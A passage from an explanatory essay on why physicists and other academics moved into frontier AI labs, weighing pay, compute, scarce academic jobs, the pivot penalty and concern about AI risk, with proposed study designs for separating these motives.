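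Pay and employment rose together, so demand from companies is the more likely explanation for most of the growth up to 2021. If a wave of worried scientists had been the main cause, their arrival should have held pay down, as the 100 physicists did in the earlier hypothetical example. Demand for researchers must instead have grown faster than the supply. Worried scientists could still have added to the growth, since a few hundred extra people would hardly show in a market growing this fast. We also can't determine the pass-through from these figures.

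Most of the people leaving universities were young. In 2021, 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 left for industry, compared with 1.1% of older ones. After 2017, the yearly rate at which the younger group left for large companies at least 20 years old rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other companies stayed at 2.6%. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to be in the first category, so the extra departures seem to have gone to companies like Google. But Google turned 20 in 2018, so some of the rise may have come from counting it as an older company, while more moves to newer firms kept the other rate steady.

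### Accepted and rejected authors

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) matched about 150,000 people worldwide who had written papers for 89 computer science conferences to their online career profiles. Three years after graduating, 5% of those who finished doctorates in 2005 worked at one of six big technology firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft), and 26% had tenure-track university jobs. For 2020 graduates, the figures were 11% and 15%.

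Academics who published at an AI conference were more than twice as likely as usual to join one of the six firms the next year, but they may have been more able or more eager to work there. To find out whether publication itself made a difference, Miserocchi and her co-authors used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that releases referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Whether a paper with middling scores is accepted involves a lot of luck. When NeurIPS, another leading conference, had some papers reviewed twice in 2014, the second review rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted.

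The study covers about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. Miserocchi and her co-authors compared accepted authors with rejected ones, giving more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in referees' scores, age, education and career history. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Among students, acceptance made men more likely to join the big firms and women more likely to take tenure-track jobs.

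This experiment is relevant to whether people who are hired displace others, but it fits two accounts. If the firms had a fixed number of posts, each lucky author took one that an almost identical rejected author could have filled. But if the firms hired everyone above a set standard, as Kuhn says Jane Street does, the paper only helped its author show that she met it, and nobody lost a place.

Large firms were relying on AI conference papers as a credential, which a physicist fresh from a physics department doesn't have. Anthropic's founders could judge a physicist without them. Some of the people they hired might therefore have struggled to get into Google at the time, although a good theorist could probably have published such a paper within a year or two and applied again.

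### Where the switchers disappear

Akcigit and his co-authors count someone as an AI researcher if they have published more papers in AI, or a neighbouring subject such as data science, than in any other field. A physicist with 30 physics papers who joins a lab and writes 12 about AI would still count as a physicist, so she would be missing from the 42,000. Jared Kaplan, who was a physics professor for years before he tried machine learning, could easily be missing for this reason.

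If she had switched sooner, with three physics papers and 12 in AI, she would count as an AI researcher under this rule, apparently from her first physics paper onwards. Her move from a physics department to a lab would look like an AI academic leaving a university, so the rule would hide her change of field in this case too.

Publication records are less likely to ever count a late switcher as having moved into AI if she works at an AI lab. AI researchers who moved to industry were publishing 64% less by the third year than those who moved between universities. Anthropic generally doesn't publish its capabilities work, so a physicist might train models there for a decade and still have more physics papers than AI papers.

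The study of computer scientists has a looser rule for inclusion, requiring only one conference paper, so it must include some former physicists. But it leaves out the many engineers at frontier labs who have never published, and its six "top firms" don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. Google DeepMind is counted as part of Alphabet and can't be separated from the rest of the company.

The dates are another problem. Akcigit's records stop in 2021, the year Anthropic began, and the vast majority of Anthropic's present staff joined later.

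The same data could produce better counts. The linked Census records cover 1.7 million scientists in every field, so a researcher with access could look for physicists who moved to AI companies. The career profiles list people's degrees. Someone would still have to search for changes of field, since both teams were studying moves from universities to companies.

That difference in subject also affects what others lose when a researcher moves. Miserocchi and her co-authors estimate that the shift to the six firms reduces the number of public AI papers by about 1,050 a year. When an AI professor joins a lab, rivals lose access to her future ideas, which may slow them a little. A physicist who joins was not publishing on AI, so the lab gains a researcher and the public loses physics papers instead.

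### The price of changing direction

Research on medical scientists suggests that changing field is expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, offered grants for particular topics. He found that it took a lot of money to get them to work on even slightly different questions. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes figures from an earlier draft. Getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change, took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies that the original funding was about $330,000 a year.

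A string theorist who starts training language models has moved much further than that. If the money needed to persuade a scientist to move rises with the distance, only an enormous sum could explain this move by itself. That makes it easier to believe physicists who give boredom, friends or fear as reasons.

But many of them gave up less than the comparison suggests. People who win large medical grants usually have laboratories, equipment and staff devoted to their topic, while a young theorist may have only a laptop and a postdoc that ends next year. Kaplan had more to lose, but he began part-time, so he could try machine learning without resigning his professorship. $1 million a year in research funds is not much to a frontier lab, so the labs could pay what most universities could not.

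Myers also found that targeted grants may repay their extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them. Something similar may happen in AI if the physicists who switch are unusually able or determined.

In *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Ryan Hill and colleagues measured how far each of millions of papers and patents was from its authors' previous work. The further people moved, the less impact the new work had. This penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades.

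The study also covers the Covid-19 pandemic, which is the closest parallel to AI risk because a danger suddenly drew in scientists from other subjects. They faced the penalty too, because good intentions and the urgency of the problem did not make up for their lack of experience.

A penalty of this kind can cancel the gain from extra entrants. Suppose 100 physicists join the labs and the pass-through is 0.5, so they displace 50 specialists. If the physicists are 70% as productive as the specialists, the labs gain the equivalent of 70 specialists and lose 50, for a net gain of 20. If the physicists are half as productive, the labs gain nothing, although they employ 50 more people.

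Amodei's theory that outsiders catch up quickly therefore holds only if machine learning is an exception or the labs are very good at picking outsiders. Both are possible. The penalty is an average over millions of papers, and Kaplan's scaling-law work of 2020 was a major pivot for him that changed what the industry did. He also had colleagues who already knew machine learning.

In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside reviewer of an earlier draft praised the data but thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the pivot penalty. Either could make newcomers' work look worse than it is. Citations also matter less at a lab than whether the next model is better.

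### When the Soviet mathematicians arrived

The best evidence on what happens to the people already in a field when newcomers arrive comes from mathematics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. They were strong in some areas and less active in others, so they competed directly with some American mathematicians and hardly at all with the rest. George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared these two groups of Americans in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012).

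Americans whose research overlapped with the newcomers' became less productive and were more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. The newcomers' work made up for this lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output had grown much, so the pass-through was low.

*Cognitive Mobility* (2015) examined what American mathematicians chose to work on. On balance, they moved away from areas that brilliant newcomers had just joined, presumably because fewer good problems were left for each of them. For some, then, displacement was milder, and they changed topic but stayed in mathematics.

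How much of this applies to AI depends on whether the number of jobs is fixed. Mathematics departments had a limited number of posts and could not hire many more people even when good candidates became available. By contrast, the number of AI researchers in American industry nearly doubled between about 2010 and 2020. OpenAI had money and unfilled posts in 2018, unlike a mathematics department in the 1990s. A lab in 2026 that can't get enough chips for its existing researchers is more like those departments.

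The Soviet mathematicians were also experts when they arrived, whereas physicists had to learn machine learning first, so the physicists would have competed less with existing AI researchers in their first year or so. A displaced AI researcher can often find work at another frontier lab. But if she changes topic, as some of the American mathematicians did, and moves to robotics or medical software, for example, the physicist has replaced her without enlarging the frontier workforce.

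### Pay, chips and the state of academia

Physicists could have moved into AI for several ordinary reasons unrelated to its risks, most obviously pay. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*), but that researcher had co-founded an AI start-up. A cosmologist who has never trained a model would not get such an offer. Physicists start on more ordinary salaries, which they could also have earned in finance, where firms were hiring them long before AI companies were. Pay therefore explains why a physicist would leave the university better than it explains why she would choose AI.

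Some academics stay at their universities despite industry offers. Fortune (2025) quotes an academic at New York University who had received "many" offers from industry and put his university work first. According to the same article, in the years before ChatGPT, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta often let established academics keep a part-time university post. Akcigit and his co-authors find some evidence of this in their records, where the share of academic AI researchers with a second job rose from 9.9% before 2017 to 11.5% afterwards. These figures omit most consulting.

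Computing power better explains the choice of AI. 张, citing The Information, traces its pull on professors back about 15 years, to the rise of deep learning and self-driving cars. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, blames the loss of faculty to AI on computing power, data and the prospect of riches when labs go public, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). University labs independently built about 65% of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s but fewer than 10% in the 2020s, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). People who wanted to work on such models increasingly had to join a company, whatever they thought of the risks.

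The labs now also have models that outsiders can't use. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), by Frazier and Stanford's Bharat Chandar, notes that OpenAI's researchers work with models months ahead of the public ones. That access is a strong attraction for a scientist who wants to see what the best systems can do, even at an equal salary.

As reasons for changing jobs, access to computing power and concern about safety can't be cleanly separated. 爱范儿 reports that when the Berkeley professor Anca Dragan joined DeepMind, she wanted the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research needs. If a survey made her choose between "compute" and "safety", either answer would be misleading.

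Academic jobs in physics are also scarce. American universities award nearly 2,000 physics doctorates a year. Surveys by the American Institute of Physics have long found that roughly half of these graduates start in temporary research posts, and that most of those who go straight into potentially permanent jobs join private companies, so leaving physics is normal. The 30 or 40 physicists whom Amodei counted at Anthropic in 2023 would be about 2% of one year's graduates, so the labs could have found that many without persuading anyone to give up a promising academic career.

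The pressure to leave may have grown since. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedical science shortly after the US government began changing its science funding in early 2025. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months before. Satisfaction with having done a doctorate fell by 16 points. These are stated intentions, and biomedical science sends few people to frontier labs. Physicists may feel the same way, but the survey didn't cover them, and funding changes that began in 2025 can't explain why Kaplan switched in 2018.

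These other causes reduce the share of moves into AI that the risk arguments probably caused. Many physicists had several sufficient reasons to enter the field: a postdoc that was ending, friends in the industry, better pay, and machines they could not use elsewhere. Losing one of these reasons would usually not have kept them out. The risk arguments mattered most for people with few other reasons, such as a tenured philosopher or a physicist who would have been equally happy at a hedge fund.

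However, the safety-branded labs contributed to some of the other causes, because the boom that followed ChatGPT raised pay and the labs' demand for chips helped concentrate them in companies.

### Eighty professors

Professors are the most visible people to have moved. In 2026 Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, joked that "I'm joining Anthropic" had become an academic meme. According to 爱范儿, The Atlantic roughly counted more than 80 current and former professors at four leading AI companies.

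The eighty professors at the four companies would together make up only 1.5% of the staff of Anthropic alone, which had about 5,300 people in September 2026. Even if every one of them had switched from physics, they would hardly affect the headcount, though a few might matter a great deal individually.

Many academics recruited by AI companies did not change field. The Information named four professors who had joined leading labs by July 2026. Three of them, Sanmi Koyejo, Bo Li and Rahul Jain, already worked on AI, and only the physicist Maissam Barkeshli came from another field. Other recruits work outside the technical staff. Tiku describes companies hiring people away from philosophy, economics and public policy departments to study AI's effects on society. Stanford's business school will be without two professors this year, Chad Jones and Andrew Hall.

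A count of professors who left for the labs also omits those, like Frazier and Chandar, who could have gone but didn't. Learning what draws academics to the labs would require comparing the two groups.

### A study that could separate the causes

Fortune (2024) reported that AI safety was helping companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic attract talent. That may well be true even if the workforce did not grow, since a lab can attract people from its rivals. A useful study would have to start with people outside AI, before anyone knew which of them would enter it.

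A study could begin with everyone who took a doctorate in physics, mathematics or neuroscience between, say, 2010 and 2024, and use career profiles or Census records to find out who entered AI, when, and at which company. The sample would include people who stayed in their field and those who tried AI and gave up.

A study would also need some people to have met the risk arguments by chance, because readers of Bostrom differ from non-readers in too many ways for a simple comparison. Effective altruist groups started at different universities in different years, often because one enthusiastic student happened to be there. If physicists at a university began entering AI more often after its group started, compared with physicists at similar universities without a group yet, the group probably contributed. But an enthusiastic student may also be a sign that interest in AI was already rising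 on that campus, so giving away copies of *Superintelligence* at random would provide stronger evidence.

If 5% of physicists normally enter AI within five years of their doctorate, and meeting the arguments about AI's risks raises that to 6%, a study would need about 8,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. The two groups together would equal about eight years' worth of American physics doctorates. A smaller study could easily miss the effect, even though one in six of the AI entrants who had met the arguments would have come because of them.

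Measuring the labs' effect requires a different comparison, which can follow the method of the ICLR study. OpenAI has run a residency for newcomers to the field, and Anthropic runs a fellowship. Each must have rejected physicists who were almost as good as the ones it accepted. If nearly all of those rejected physicists were working at Google or another frontier lab two years later, the programmes mostly chose among people who would have entered AI anyway. If most had gone back to physics or into finance, the programmes added people to AI.

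If the study adjusted for pay and computing power and attributed whatever remained to concern about safety, it would remove part of the safety-branded labs' effect, because those labs helped to raise pay and gather chips. It would do better to report the effect of the arguments with pay as it was, and to estimate separately how the labs affected pay.

It would be cheaper to show physicists pairs of invented job offers that differ in salary, computing power, freedom to publish and the employer's commitment to safety, and ask which they would take. With enough answers, economists could estimate how much salary physicists would give up for each feature. People are more willing to sacrifice pay for their principles in hypothetical choices than in real ones, so the results would probably exaggerate the importance of safety.

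None of this would show whether a lab that suddenly got more good applicants hired more people or just rejected more applicants. Finding out would require the lab's hiring records and budgets.

Akcigit and his co-authors did not ask researchers about their motives, nor did Miserocchi and her co-authors. People who argue about the labs don't seem to cite any study that separates fear of AI from pay, computing power and the lack of academic jobs as motives. The labs could do part of such a study with their own records, by checking what happened to the physicists they almost hired.
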